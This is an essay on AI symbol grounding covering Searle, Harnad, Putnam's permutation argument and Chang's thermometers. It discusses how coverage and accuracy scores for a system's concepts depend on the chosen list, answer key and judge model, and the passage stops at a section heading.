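# Measuring how completely and accurately an AI system's concepts match the world, and whether its account of its own knowledge can be trusted

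## What grounding is and what a score for it would measure

In artificial intelligence, grounding is the link between a system's symbols or internal states and the things in the world they are about. A program that prints the word *cat* has grounded it if something in the program itself, and not just the reader's knowledge, ties the word to cats. Philosophers have disputed since at least 1980 whether a computer can have such a link. Anyone testing a working system also has the more practical task of measuring how much of the world the system has concepts for and how well those concepts fit. Large language models (LLMs), which developers train on very large bodies of text to predict the next word, complicate this testing because they can be asked what they know and will answer fluently, but may be wrong.

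### The Chinese Room and the dictionary

The philosopher Searle (1980), in *The Chinese Room*, imagined himself locked in a room with a large batch of Chinese writing. He knew no Chinese, so the characters were "meaningless squiggles" to him, but he had rules in English for correlating one batch of characters with another. Even if he followed the rules so well that his replies looked exactly like a native speaker's, he would still not understand Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program also only manipulates shapes by rule, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that he meant this to apply to any future digital computer too.

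*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) summarizes Searle as saying that adding cameras and microphones would not answer his argument, because they supply "just more Chinese". Their signals would reach the man in the room as further symbols.

The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the difficulty its present name in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), where he asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each word you look up leads only to more words, and you never learn what any of them means. Harnad thought an adult might just manage it, as cryptologists do with ancient languages, because an adult already has a first language and some experience of the world. He saw no way off the "merry-go-round" for someone learning a first language this way, and he put a purely symbolic program in the same position. *Hidden Structure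 and Function in the Lexicon* (2013) analyses dictionaries as networks of words and concludes that every dictionary is approximate and, at some level, circular.

Harnad proposed tying a base layer of words to the senses. A system would first form analog copies of the shapes that reach its sensors, which would let it tell one horse from another and judge how alike they are. It would then learn which features reliably separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the name *horse* to the output of a detector for those features. Words grounded this way can define further words, in strings of the form "An X is a Y that is Z", so only some of the vocabulary needs direct contact with the world. In *Afterthoughts on grounding prompted by DeepSeek*, a written exchange with a chatbot, Harnad uses the name MinSet for the smallest set of words that could define the rest of a dictionary.

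### From symbols to vectors

Harnad aimed his argument at programs in which a programmer writes the symbols and the rules. SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd developed at MIT in 1968, moved simulated blocks in response to typed commands, and the word *block* meant whatever Winograd's code made it mean. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) asks whether and how the problem applies to an LLM, which has no hand-written meanings.

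An LLM splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), encodes each token as a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and estimates how probable each possible next token is. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to make the token that actually came next more probable. After many adjustments, tokens that occur in similar contexts have vectors close to one another. The vector for *cat* is less arbitrary than a programmer's symbol because its position reflects how people use the word. A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing a particular text.

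None of this gives the model access to anything outside text. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that Harnad's problem returns in a new form, the vector grounding problem. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches students that text, like symbols, is ungrounded.

Some of the disagreement comes from using "grounding" in different senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five. Referential grounding connects a representation to things in the world, sensorimotor grounding to sensory and motor representations, relational grounding to other words, communicative grounding to what speakers have settled between them in conversation, and epistemic grounding to a body of stored knowledge. They argue that only referential grounding bears on whether an LLM's states are about anything.

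### Whether text alone is enough

In the *Afterthoughts*, Harnad calls LLMs "just ungrounded tools (like dictionaries) for the grounded user". He argues that connecting words to their referents is part of linguistic ability, and that a system shows this ability only if it can interact with those referents in the world, open-endedly and as well as a person can. A text-only model does not meet this condition because it cannot act on the things it describes, for example by picking up a cup.

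Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, sorts positions in the debate by the kind of meaning they grant LLMs. Inferential semantics concerns relations between pieces of text, for example that buying a car implies buying a vehicle. Referential semantics concerns what words pick out. Søgaard places Searle and a 2020 paper by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller at the sceptical end. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only to predict word forms learns only form, and that "learning meaning requires more than form". Other writers grant LLMs only inferential semantics. Among those who also grant reference, some base it on a match between the model's internal structure and the world's. Others base it on chains of use, just as a man is called James because he was baptised with that name and other people picked it up, whatever he is like. The last of Søgaard's five standard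 positions grants reference only to chatbots, which have learned from human feedback.

Søgaard objects that Bender and Koller's conclusion depends on a further premise, that syntax can never give rise to semantics, and that this premise is an empirical claim. He argues that LLMs can memorise only a small part of their training text, so they have to guess the rest, and guessing well requires a grasp of how things are related. He also notes that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries by aligning the vector spaces of two languages without supervision, which would be odd if models had learned only relations within a language. He says this supports *weak* referential semantics, meaning alignment with other representations of the world, such as images or another language. The qualification matters because a sceptic can accept that two vector spaces match and still ask what ties either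 one to the world. They might match because the people who wrote both bodies of text live in the same world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's history can connect its internal states to the world. Cojocariu's *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?* reconstructs their argument from a 2025 version of their paper, although the journal issue it appears in is dated 2023. On their account, an internal state refers to something in the world if it carries information about that thing through a causal chain, and if some process selected the state for carrying that information. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training favours the kinds of answers that human raters score highly, seems to meet both conditions. Raters reward factual answers, so training keeps the internal states that track facts. On this view, having a body or a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for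 grounding.

Søgaard replies with a thought experiment in which a model already handles dialogue so well that training on feedback changes none of its parameters. The models before and after training are identical, yet only the second would refer to anything, and the same difference would hold between their copies. Søgaard finds this absurd. Someone who ties meaning to history can accept it, since a perfect counterfeit banknote is still counterfeit even though it matches a genuine one in every detail. The objection also applies less directly to Coelho Mollo and Millière than he supposes. They treat models trained on feedback as the clearest case, but in Cojocariu's reconstruction they argue that next-token training can also select for states that track the world.

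Cojocariu argues that a causal chain back to the world is not enough to ground an LLM's concepts. A frog's fly detector activates because a fly is in view and stops when the fly leaves. An LLM's states for *fire* come from the writing of people who had encountered fire, and he writes that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". He imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. Living there changes how they use *heavy*, *outside* and *storm*, but the model keeps recommending a step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

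The example is less decisive than it looks. A person who has only read about Mars also revises her beliefs about it only when new reports arrive, and few would deny that her word *Mars* refers to Mars. Cojocariu could answer that she has at least breathed air and lifted weights, whereas the model has had no contact with the world at all. The central disagreement seems to be whether reference can be inherited entirely from other people's contact with the world. He adds that no evaluation conducted in language could distinguish genuine grounding from sufficiently powerful linguistic mastery. If he is right, a high score on a question-and-answer test does nothing to settle the philosophical dispute. Such a test would still catch the advice about fresh air, provided that its answer key was based on conditions on Mars.

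### Coverage and accuracy

*Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified* (Armstrong, 2020) treats grounding as a matter of degree. Armstrong imagines a detailed encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. We could learn almost nothing from it until we found a short bilingual key, and then we could learn a great deal about the world. To get the same information from a random text of the same length, we would need a key so large that it contained all the information itself. The encyclopaedia differs from the random text because someone who knew about the world wrote it. Armstrong concludes that we should ask what a system's symbols are grounded as, and in what contexts, and expect a messy empirical answer.

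An empirical answer has to consider how many concepts a system has. Søgaard requires a "world model" (a network of concepts that supports inferences) to cover a sizeable share of everyday concepts. He admits that there is no principled cut-off, but a list of two word pairs is too short to be an English–German dictionary. Coverage, or completeness, is the share of a stated list of things for which the system has a usable concept or fact. It is separate from accuracy, which is how closely the system's concepts or facts agree with some outside standard. The same system can get a different accuracy score under a different standard.

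In an invented example, an examiner lists 1,000 things. The system has usable concepts for 600 of them, and 480 of those concepts are right. Coverage is 600/1,000, or 60%, and accuracy is 480/600, or 80%. The system both covers and gets right 480 of the 1,000 things, or 48%, which is coverage multiplied by accuracy.

| Case | List | Usable | Right | Coverage | Accuracy | Joint share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
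| Original | 1,000 | 600 | 480 | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Longer list | 2,000 | 600 | 480 | 30% | 80% | 24% |
| Padded concepts | 1,000 | 1,000 | 520 | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| Narrowed concepts | 1,000 | 300 | 291 | 30% | 97% | 29.1% |

The examiner made the longer list by adding 1,000 things that the system lacks. This halved the system's coverage, although the system itself did not change. A coverage figure therefore means very little without the list used to calculate it.

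The last two rows keep the original list and change the system. In the padded case, the system makes a hasty guess at each of the 400 things it lacked and gets 40 right. Coverage rises to 100%, but accuracy falls to 52%. In the narrowed case, the system keeps only its 300 safest concepts. Accuracy rises to 97%, but coverage falls by half. A developer who reports only one of the two numbers can raise that number without making the system better.

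Combining them into a single figure leaves the problem in place. Padding raises the joint share from 48% to 52%, so this measure rewards guessing. Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search engines, call the example's accuracy *precision* and its joint share *recall*. They often combine the two in the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean. The same padding lowers F1 from 60% to 52%. Whether guessing improves the score therefore depends on which summary the examiner picks, so it is safer to publish the counts.

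### Having a concept, knowing a fact and claiming to know it

The example doesn't specify what "usable" means. A model may have a concept of Vienna, in that it distinguishes Vienna from Venice and uses the name consistently, but lack the fact that Vienna is in Austria. It may have that fact but deny knowing it when asked. It may also claim to know the populations of all Vienna's districts and then give wrong figures.

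Behaviour does not always distinguish the first two. Armstrong describes an agent that has only ever seen white rabbits. Its word for them may mean "white rabbit", or it may mean "rabbit" while the agent also believes that all rabbits are white. The agent would act the same way in either case in every situation it has met so far, so an examiner has to show it a brown rabbit to tell which is true.

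A model can also get facts from either its trained weights or a search engine. Parametric knowledge is what it can supply from the weights alone. Search lets a model answer many questions that it otherwise could not, so an examiner who wants to measure parametric knowledge has to switch search off.

Besides asking test questions, researchers can examine that knowledge in two ways. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property off the model's activations, such as whether a city is in Europe. A successful probe is evidence that the activations carry the information, but the model may not use it when answering. Researchers can also ask the model for a self-report, which is any statement it makes about its own knowledge, states or reasoning. If the system in the example claimed to have concepts for 700 of the 1,000 things, that would be a self-report, and it would not change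 the 600 or the 480, which came from testing.

### Proposals for a two-number score

Nobody appears to have published a worked-out score that pairs completeness with accuracy for semantic grounding. The nearest measures are soundness and completeness in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Semantic Relation Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models* (2024), which tests whether models can supply words that stand in a given relation to a target word. Suppose the relation is "is a kind of", the target is *robin*, and the accepted answers are *bird*, *songbird*, *animal* and *vertebrate*. The examiner prompts the model and takes its ranked list of predictions. Soundness is 1 if the top prediction is an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. Completeness is the share of accepted answers that appear in the top *k* predictions, where *k* is the number of accepted answers or the length of the model's list, whichever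 is smaller. A model that predicts *bird*, *animal*, *tree*, *nest* scores 1 for soundness and 2/4 for completeness. The relation's score on each measure is the average over several prompts for each target, and then over targets.

Anyone with the word lists can compute this two-number score, but it falls short of a grounding score in two respects. First, completeness here counts only right answers, so it corresponds to the joint share in the example above and treats a wrong answer the same as a missing one. Second, the test compares words only with other words. In Søgaard's terms, it measures inferential semantics, and a model could do well on it without any link to actual robins.

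Researchers have also evaluated completeness and accuracy in ontologies, which are structured inventories of the concepts in a field. In *Specific Domain Ontology Construction Using Large Language Models* (2026), specialists graded two models' ontologies on five dimensions, including accuracy and coverage. The model labelled 4 listed more concepts than the one labelled 3.5 in almost every case, but 3.5 scored higher on precision, as one would expect if longer lists contain more padding. However, the marks are expert impressions rather than counts against a list, and the overall score is an unweighted mean of all five dimensions.

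Other scores with similar names measure different things. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a statement is grounded if a body of text supports it. The paper reports a trade-off between F1 and coverage, which seems to be the share of statements on which the method gives a verdict. In one test, F1 was 84% at 50% coverage. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) uses a second LLM to award up to 60 points for symbol grounding. The score is supposed to reflect the quality of a model's internal representation, but the second LLM is given only the model's text output, and the total doesn't separate omissions from errors.

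The lack of an agreed answer key is an old problem. In 1996, *Towards Understanding Spontaneous Speech* scored spoken dialogue systems by "concept accuracy", comparing the system's interpretation of an utterance with a reference answer. The paper had to define its own format for those answers because computational linguists did not agree on what a correct semantic representation was. *Emergent Language* (2024), a survey of research on the codes that artificial agents develop among themselves, reports that grounding metrics in that field also need a reference, either an oracle or some precursor in natural language. One metric it describes compares the statistics of the agents' messages with those of human language, but a word can match on those statistics and still stand for a completely different concept in each language.

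In *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) have the auditor declare the scoring standard in advance and report a profile of several measurements instead of one score. The profile includes accuracy for single symbols and for combinations of them, but it doesn't measure how much of the world the symbols cover. An auditor who wanted to measure coverage would have to supply a list of what the symbols should cover and do the counting separately.

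## Choosing a standard without assuming the answer

The examiner in the invented example needed a list of 1,000 things and an answer key before she could score anything. Whoever writes the list and key already has concepts, and these can shape both. A score is circular when something the examiner put into the test reappears as a finding about the system. Circularity can be harmless or can make the score worthless, depending on where it enters.

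### How circularity gets into a score

A list of what exists reflects how its writers divide up the world. Quigley and Maynard mention Yélî Dnye, a language of Papua New Guinea whose speakers describe colours with words derived from objects. If an auditor scored a system trained on that language against English colour terms, a low mark would not be evidence of poor grounding.

A list in a single language still requires decisions. Collier, Liu and Shareghi (2022), in *On Reality and the Limits of Language Data*, tested language models on everyday physical facts, such as whether coal is shinier than aluminium foil. The three researchers answered 320 such questions independently and treated their agreed answers as the truth about objective reality. They disagreed at first on 52 of the questions, or about 16%. Some disputes concerned word senses, such as whether *impure* means mixed with foreign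 matter or morally corrupt. Others concerned how likely an effect has to be before one thing "will cause" another. The researchers discussed every dispute and either reworded the question or agreed on a single reading. Where they kept the wording and chose a reading, a model that took the word in its other sense would lose a mark for its interpretation of English rather than for a mistake about the world.

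None of this makes a human list false. The philosopher Hilary Putnam noted in *Models and Reality* (1980) that some rational beings might have no word for earthquakes, but he saw no reason to conclude that our own statements about earthquakes are neither true nor false. Still, a coverage score measures how much of the list an AI system's concepts cover, not how much of everything that exists.

Decoders are a more serious source of circularity. An examiner needs a rule to read meanings off a model's activations, and she may have to supply it herself. Suppose she assigns ten cities ten random vectors and then writes a table that pairs each vector with the right country. The table scores ten out of ten, although the vectors contain no information about geography. All the information is in the table, as it was in the oversized key to Armstrong's random text. Probes are less extreme, but a large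 enough probe can learn part of the answer from its own training examples. The examiner can check for this by training the same probe on the activations of a network with random weights. If the probe does nearly as well there, the original score is weak evidence of what the model learned.

If a second model grades the answers, the result depends on which mistakes the two models share. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 800 are right, and a judge model trained on much the same text would have given 120 of the same 200 wrong answers. The judge accepts those 120 along with the 800, so the examiner reports an accuracy of 92% when the true figure is 80%. The more closely the judge resembles the model, the higher the reported accuracy. In the extreme case, the model grades itself. If it has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and mark it correct.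 Self-grading can catch slips, where the model answers differently on a second attempt, but if the model makes the same error every time, self-grading measures only its consistency.

The examiner could replace the judge model with a person, who didn't learn everything from the same text. But people judge by what they already believe. Cojocariu points out that the raters who score a model's answers during training compare each answer with their own beliefs, and that the model receives only a number.

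### Comparing beliefs with the world

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the general form of this worry in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). Suppose you believe there is a cat on the mat, and you look to check. You now also believe that you see a cat there, and you can compare the two beliefs. On Davidson's view, you cannot compare either belief with the sensation you had when you looked. The sensation caused your second belief, but it is not a claim, so it can neither agree nor conflict with a belief, nor be a reason for holding one. If you distrust your eyes and take a photograph, you end up with a belief about the photograph. Every check gives you another belief, so you never compare a belief directly with the world.

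Davidson argued that most of any believer's beliefs must be true. He reasoned that anyone interpreting an unknown speaker has to work out what the sentences mean from the circumstances that prompt them. If the presence of a cat regularly prompts a certain sentence, the interpreter will take the sentence to be about cats. A speaker who was wrong about nearly everything would give the interpreter nothing to work from.

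Critics attacked both parts of this view. John McDowell, in *Mind and World* (1994), objected that if experience only causes beliefs, the world puts no rational check on them, and it becomes hard to see why they are about the world at all. He held that experience already presents things as being a certain way, so seeing that the cat is on the mat can itself be your reason for believing it. Susan Haack, in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), compared knowledge to a crossword, where the entries have to fit both one another and the clues, which stand for experience. Sceptics thought Davidson's guarantee of mostly true beliefs was too easily satisfied. If a computer had always fed a brain in a vat its sensations, an interpreter following Davidson might credit the brain with mostly true beliefs, but they would be beliefs about the computer.

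An examiner should also be wary of the guarantee because of how she interprets the system. If she gives its symbols whatever meanings make most of its statements true, she will find that most of its statements are true. Her rule of interpretation has then produced part of the accuracy score, as the table of cities did.

The argument about comparison is a weaker objection, because it applies as much to someone checking a shelf with a tape measure as to someone scoring an LLM. It shows that a score always compares the system's claims with claims that somebody else accepts. A perfect score therefore means perfect agreement with the answer key, and a system that is right where the key is wrong loses marks. But some keys are still better than others. An examiner who looks at the mat forms a belief that doesn't depend on the system's output or its training text, whereas a judge model's verdict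 may depend heavily on that text.

### What a perfect truth score leaves open

Davidson's argument is about how anyone could establish that a claim is true. W. V. Quine and Putnam raised a different problem, which remains even if the examiner knows whether each sentence is true.

In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also refer to attached rabbit parts or to a brief stage in a rabbit's history, since both are present whenever a rabbit is. She might point twice and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but she would have to translate "the same as". If she translates it as "belongs to the same animal as", the answers also fit rabbit parts. Quine called this the inscrutability of reference.

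We can illustrate Putnam's version, the permutation argument, with three objects. A cat is named *Mia*, a dog *Rex* and a stone *Rocky*. The language has two predicates, *is a cat* and *is alive*, and one relation, *chases*. The dog chases the cat, and nothing else chases anything. We then replace the cat with the dog, the dog with the stone and the stone with the cat in everything the words stand for.

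| Expression | Intended reading | Permuted reading |
|---|---|---|
| *Mia* | the cat | the dog |
| *Rex* | the dog | the stone |
| *Rocky* | the stone | the cat |
| *is a cat* | applies to the cat | applies to the dog |
| *is alive* | applies to the cat and the dog | applies to the dog and the stone |
| *chases* | holds from the dog to the cat | holds from the stone to the dog |

"Mia is a cat" is true on the intended reading because *Mia* names the cat. On the permuted reading *Mia* names the dog, but *is a cat* now applies to the dog, so the sentence is still true. "Rocky is alive" is false on both readings. On the intended reading *Rocky* names the stone, and *is alive* doesn't apply to the stone. On the permuted reading *Rocky* names the cat, but *is alive* no longer applies to the cat. "Rex chases Mia" stays true and "Mia chases Rex" stays false. The language has 15 simple sentences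 (three with *is a cat*, three with *is alive* and nine with *chases*), and the same four are true on both readings.

The result does not depend on the details. Let *I(a)* be the thing a name *a* stands for, and *I(F)* the set of things a predicate *F* applies to. The sentence "*a* is *F*" is true when *I(a)* is in *I(F)*. Let π be any rearrangement of the objects that sends no two objects to the same one. On the permuted reading, *a* stands for π(*I(a)*), and *F* applies to the objects that π sends the members of *I(F)* to. Since π keeps distinct objects distinct, π(*I(a)*) is in the new set exactly when *I(a)* was in the old one. Sentences with *not* and *and* get their truth values from simpler sentences, and *every* and *some* range over the same objects as before, so every sentence in the language keeps its truth value.

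Three names can be matched to three objects in six ways, so the intended reading has five alternatives. With ten names and ten objects, it has 3,628,799. Even if a system answered every true-or-false question correctly, its answers would fit all of these readings equally well, so asking more questions of the same kind would not rule any of them out.

Putnam used the case of *cat* and *dog* changing places, and he extended the problem to computers. If a computer's understanding of its inner language is only a program, and the program refers only to what is inside the computer, he could not see how the symbols would come to stand for things outside it. He did not think our own word *cat* might really refer to something else. PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* describes the argument as a *reductio*, which refutes a view by showing that it leads to an absurd result. Putnam's target was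 metaphysical realism, roughly the view that truth is a match between our words and a world independent of them, so that even an ideal theory could be false.

### Causes, and "just more theory"

The obvious reply is that cats, not dogs, cause people to say *cat*. Much of this thinking goes back to Putnam (1973), who argued in *Meaning and reference* that a person's psychological state does not settle what her words refer to. He described a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid people call *water* looks and behaves like ours but has a different chemical composition. Two people could be alike in every inner respect and still refer to different liquids, because different liquids surround them. Philosophers call such views externalist. In the three-object example, an externalist would reject the permuted reading because the cat, not the dog, causes people to use the name *Mia*.

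By 1980 Putnam no longer thought this would help. He argued that writing down a causal theory of reference is "just adding more theory", whose words can also be reinterpreted. Suppose we add the sentence "*Mia* refers to whatever causes people to say *Mia*". On the intended reading, *causes* relates the cat to uses of *Mia*. On the permuted reading, it relates the dog to those uses, and the sentence is still true. The causal theory would fix reference only if the word *causes* already referred to one definite relation.

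Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, answered that this misunderstands what a constraint is. The causal theorist requires that the things a word refers to really cause its use, not just that a correct reading make the sentences of her theory true. The permuted reading fails this requirement because the dog doesn't cause anybody to say *Mia*, however we reinterpret the word *causes*. Lewis also explained that the argument tends to stall because a challenger can always ask how the words in the latest answer got their reference. Under these rules, the respondent cannot win even if her words refer in just the way she describes.

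Rather than rely on causes, Lewis thought that some things are better suited to be referents than others because their boundaries follow real similarities and differences in nature. Silver things form a better class than green things, and both are far better than a random assortment. This would rule out wildly jumbled interpretations, but it gives little help in choosing between a cat and a dog, which are equally natural objects. In Putnam's view, either the way we use a language already fixes its interpretation or nothing can. An interpretation on which *cat* refers to dogs is then unintended simply because that isn't what we mean by *cat*.

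Lewis's point about constraints seems right. If causes fix reference, an examiner learns about reference by investigating those causes, not by collecting more sentences, even sentences about causes. She can put the dog where the cat was, or cover the camera, and see whether the system still outputs *Mia*. She can't do this directly with a text-only model. Putnam noted that textbooks may be the main cause of our beliefs about electrons, so a causal theorist has to explain why *electron* doesn't refer to textbooks. An LLM has learned everything from text, so the theorist would have to explain this for every word.

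### Declaring the standard

An examiner can start by publishing her standard. Collier and colleagues reported their question counts, the number of disputes and the reasons for them, so readers can judge how far to trust the answer key. They also used a second standard, made up of questions on which at least 80% of 61 participants agreed. Quigley and Maynard suggest scoring against several standards when the people who would set them disagree. Publishing the standard deals fairly well with the circularity of lists, because a rival can write another list and compare the results. It does much less about shared errors, because a judge model's mistakes stay in the score even when the examiner names the judge.

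Quigley and Maynard also separate what belongs to the system, which they call the agent, from what belongs to the auditor. The agent's side has the symbols, an encoder that turns them into internal states, readouts that turn those states into meanings, the mechanisms inside these, and the history that produced them. The auditor's side has the target meanings, the measure of how far apart two meanings are, the test items and the tolerances. The two sides share only the space of possible meanings, which for a household robot might be the objects in a room. A symbol's realized meaning is the one the system's own encoder and readout give it, written *g(σ) = A(Φ(σ))*, where σ is the symbol, Φ the encoder and *A* the readout.

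They then require that no description of the agent's side mention anything on the auditor's side. This gives an invariance proposition: if two auditors apply different standards to the same agent in the same space of meanings, everything on the agent's side stays the same, and only the scores differ. Suppose a shelf holds ten vessels, and a robot treats the six with handles as mugs. One auditor counts the same six as mugs and gives the robot ten out of ten. Another also counts two beakers without handles and gives it eight, although the robot's concept is the same in both audits.

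The proof takes one step because the result is built into the rule. The proposition is still useful because it prevents an auditor from presenting a change of key as a change in the system, but it doesn't establish which auditor has the better key. Quigley and Maynard admit that agreement with the target may show only that the system conforms to an analyst's assignment, not that the assignment captures the system's own content. They say that stating the standard openly doesn't resolve this objection, though it lets other people inspect the standard and try alternatives.

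The permutation argument shows that a test's result can depend on who supplies the readout. Suppose a text-only model has an internal state for *Mia*, and an auditor's readout and key both pair it with the cat. A second auditor swaps the cat and the dog in both her readout and her key. The same model gets a perfect score on both tests, although *Mia* means the cat in the first and the dog in the second. If the system is instead a robot whose gripper closes on the cat, that action is the readout, so the second auditor can change only her key, and the robot then fails her test. Quigley and Maynard therefore treat a readout supplied by the auditor as part of the instrument, and they don't credit its results to the system without further evidence.

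### Unseen cases and independent instruments

Testing on cases that are new to both the system and the decoder rules out the table of cities, which has no entry for an eleventh city. It can also distinguish between hypotheses that fit all the earlier evidence, as the brown rabbit did for Armstrong's agent. Tests of action also don't require the examiner to interpret an answer, since she can ask for Mia and see whether the cat arrives.

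This doesn't refute the permutation argument. A determined opponent can reinterpret *arrives*, and Putnam argued that pointing to observations we could have made doesn't help either, because "could have" also needs an interpretation. But the examiner can do her work without refuting the argument. She can use her own word *cat* in the ordinary way while she investigates the system's, just as a linguist uses English to describe another language. Her practical worry is shortcuts. A robot may bring the red mug every time because it is always the nearest, so she has to move the mugs around. She also needs another test for words such as *justice*, which don't name anything a robot could fetch. For these, Quigley and Maynard would have her test the inferences the system draws, or whether its use of the word fits social norms, and both tests again rely on a human answer key.

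Using several instruments helps to the extent that they fail in different ways. Suppose each of three judges accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three accept the same wrong answer only 0.1% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the figure is still 10%, and the second and third judges add nothing. Full independence is hard to achieve, since judge models, reference works and human graders all draw on much the same body of writing. An examiner will probably do better by combining a question, a probe and an action than by putting the same question to three judges. Even then, if she chose the categories for all three, their agreement is not evidence that the categories were good.

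### Thermometers before temperature

Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how physicists validated thermometers without an independent standard. To check a thermometer, you have to compare its readings with the true temperature, but you need a thermometer to find the true temperature. Early instrument makers set mercury, alcohol and air thermometers to agree at the freezing and boiling points of water, and found that they disagreed in between. At most one of these substances could be expanding evenly with temperature, and nobody could tell which, if any, without already having a trustworthy thermometer.

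People began with their sense of hot and cold, which is crude but good enough to confirm that the liquid in a tube rises when things get warmer. Once they trusted the tube, they could use it to correct their senses. If you have had one hand in cold water and the other in hot, lukewarm water feels warm to the first and cool to the second, but the tube shows a single temperature. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of the same type agreed with each other, which required no theory of heat. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so he preferred air. Around the same time and in the following years, William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, worked out a theoretical definition of temperature, which physicists could then use to correct the air thermometer.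 Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. Each stage relies on a provisional standard, and a later stage may correct the standard it started from.

Regnault's test applies quite directly to grounding. An examiner can change something that ought not to matter, such as the wording of a question or the examples used to train a probe, and see whether the reading changes. If two probes give different meanings to the same internal state, she knows that at least one is wrong, even if she doesn't know the right meaning. Passing the test doesn't show that an instrument is right, because instruments can agree with each other and all be wrong in the same way, as several judge models trained on the same text might be.

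The later part of the story may not carry over to meaning. Temperature turned out to be a single quantity, tied by well-tested laws to pressure, volume and energy, and physicists could correct their instruments against these laws. No comparable laws connect the meaning of a symbol to other measurable quantities. For the same reason, a comparison that Quigley and Maynard draw makes their proposition look somewhat stronger than it is. They say that an auditor's choice of standard leaves the system's meanings unchanged, just as the conventional fixed points of a temperature scale leave the measured property unchanged. But a simple formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so nobody has to choose between them, whereas no formula converts a score under one account of *mug* into a score under another.

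### Scoring is a different job from explaining

A well-known requirement, the zero semantical commitment condition, might seem to rule out all of these methods because they all use human meanings. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi proposed it in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005). Under this condition, an account of how a system's symbols get their meaning can't assume that the system starts with any meanings built in, or that someone who already understands the symbols supplies them from outside. The account may give the system other resources, such as senses, computing power and the ability to act. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight strategies and concluded that all of them broke the condition. Harnad's proposal breaks it if the network for detecting horses learns from examples that a person has already labelled *horse*.

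The condition is strict. Children learn most of their words from adults who already know what the words mean, so an account of how a child's words get their meaning would also have to start before anyone had a language. That is reasonable if the aim is to explain how meaning arose at all, but it would be odd to demand this of an examiner who wants to know whether a particular system's concepts match a particular standard.

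Her answer key contains human meanings, but she doesn't offer it as an explanation of anything. Quigley and Maynard therefore allow that a system may pass their audit even if the account given of its meanings breaks Taddeo and Floridi's condition. For example, a designer could install a table that pairs every symbol with its target meaning. The system would be perfectly accurate by construction, and the explanation of its meanings would be that the designer supplied them. Conversely, a robot that developed its concepts entirely from its own dealings with the world might satisfy the condition but score badly because those concepts were few and inaccurate.

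The examiner also has to keep the two jobs separate in practice. If developers train a system on her answer key, her own assignments help produce the answers she then marks as correct.

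## Measuring how much a system's concepts cover

An examiner can take the denominator of a coverage score from a dictionary, an ontology of one field, a public database of facts such as Wikidata, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions), or a list of what a particular job involves.

The score can change a great deal even between two dictionaries. *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, 2014) analysed four English ones. Cambridge has 25,132 entries and Merriam-Webster has 91,388, counting only the first meaning of each word. A system with usable concepts for 20,000 words that appear in both would cover 80% of Cambridge but only 22% of Merriam-Webster. Counting every meaning in Cambridge raises the denominator to 47,147 and lowers coverage to 42%. The low score against Merriam-Webster isn't necessarily a failing, since many of its entries are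 scientific terms that most people don't know either.

The Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 human diseases, allows a precise score, but only in its own field. Wikidata is far broader, but volunteers decide what goes into it, and a system gets no credit for a concept they left out. A list of the concepts a system needs for its job is usually the shortest. A kitchen robot may need to recognise only 200 objects, and its owner will learn more from a score of 195 out of 200 than from the percentage of Merriam-Webster entries the robot covers.

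### Size, depth and breadth

Some developers have avoided the choice by reporting only the numerator. In *Measuring Semantic Coverage*, Nirenburg, Mahesh and Beale (1996) objected to claims such as "over 50,000 concepts in the ontology", because an entry can contain a lot of information or almost none. They proposed measuring language-processing systems on three scales. Size is the number of entries, depth is how much information each entry contains, and breadth is the range of kinds of information, which determines how many language problems (ambiguous words, pronouns, figures of speech) the system can handle.

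Nirenburg and his colleagues proposed measuring an ontology by the number of properties and links per concept, the number of kinds of link besides "is a kind of", the number of dictionary entries per concept and, last on their list, the total number of concepts. They then compared some systems of the day. Boris, a story-understanding program, had deep knowledge of a narrow world and could process only a handful of texts. The translation system Pangloss had an ontology of more than 50,000 entries, but each recorded little beyond what the thing was a kind of and what it was part of. Pangloss therefore lacked the information to interpret words used figuratively. Mikrokosmos, which Nirenburg had worked on, was the one system that did well on all three scales.

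Nirenburg and colleagues gave only rough positions on a chart, with no numbers, and described the scheme as a first attempt. They also treated correctness as a separate matter. Their objection applies to LLMs, although an LLM has no entries to count. If one model can name 1,000 birds and supply one fact about each, and another can name 100 and supply 20 facts about each, the second supplies twice as many facts. An examiner who reports only the number of birds will rank the first model higher, which is wrong for most purposes.

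### Completeness without an outside list

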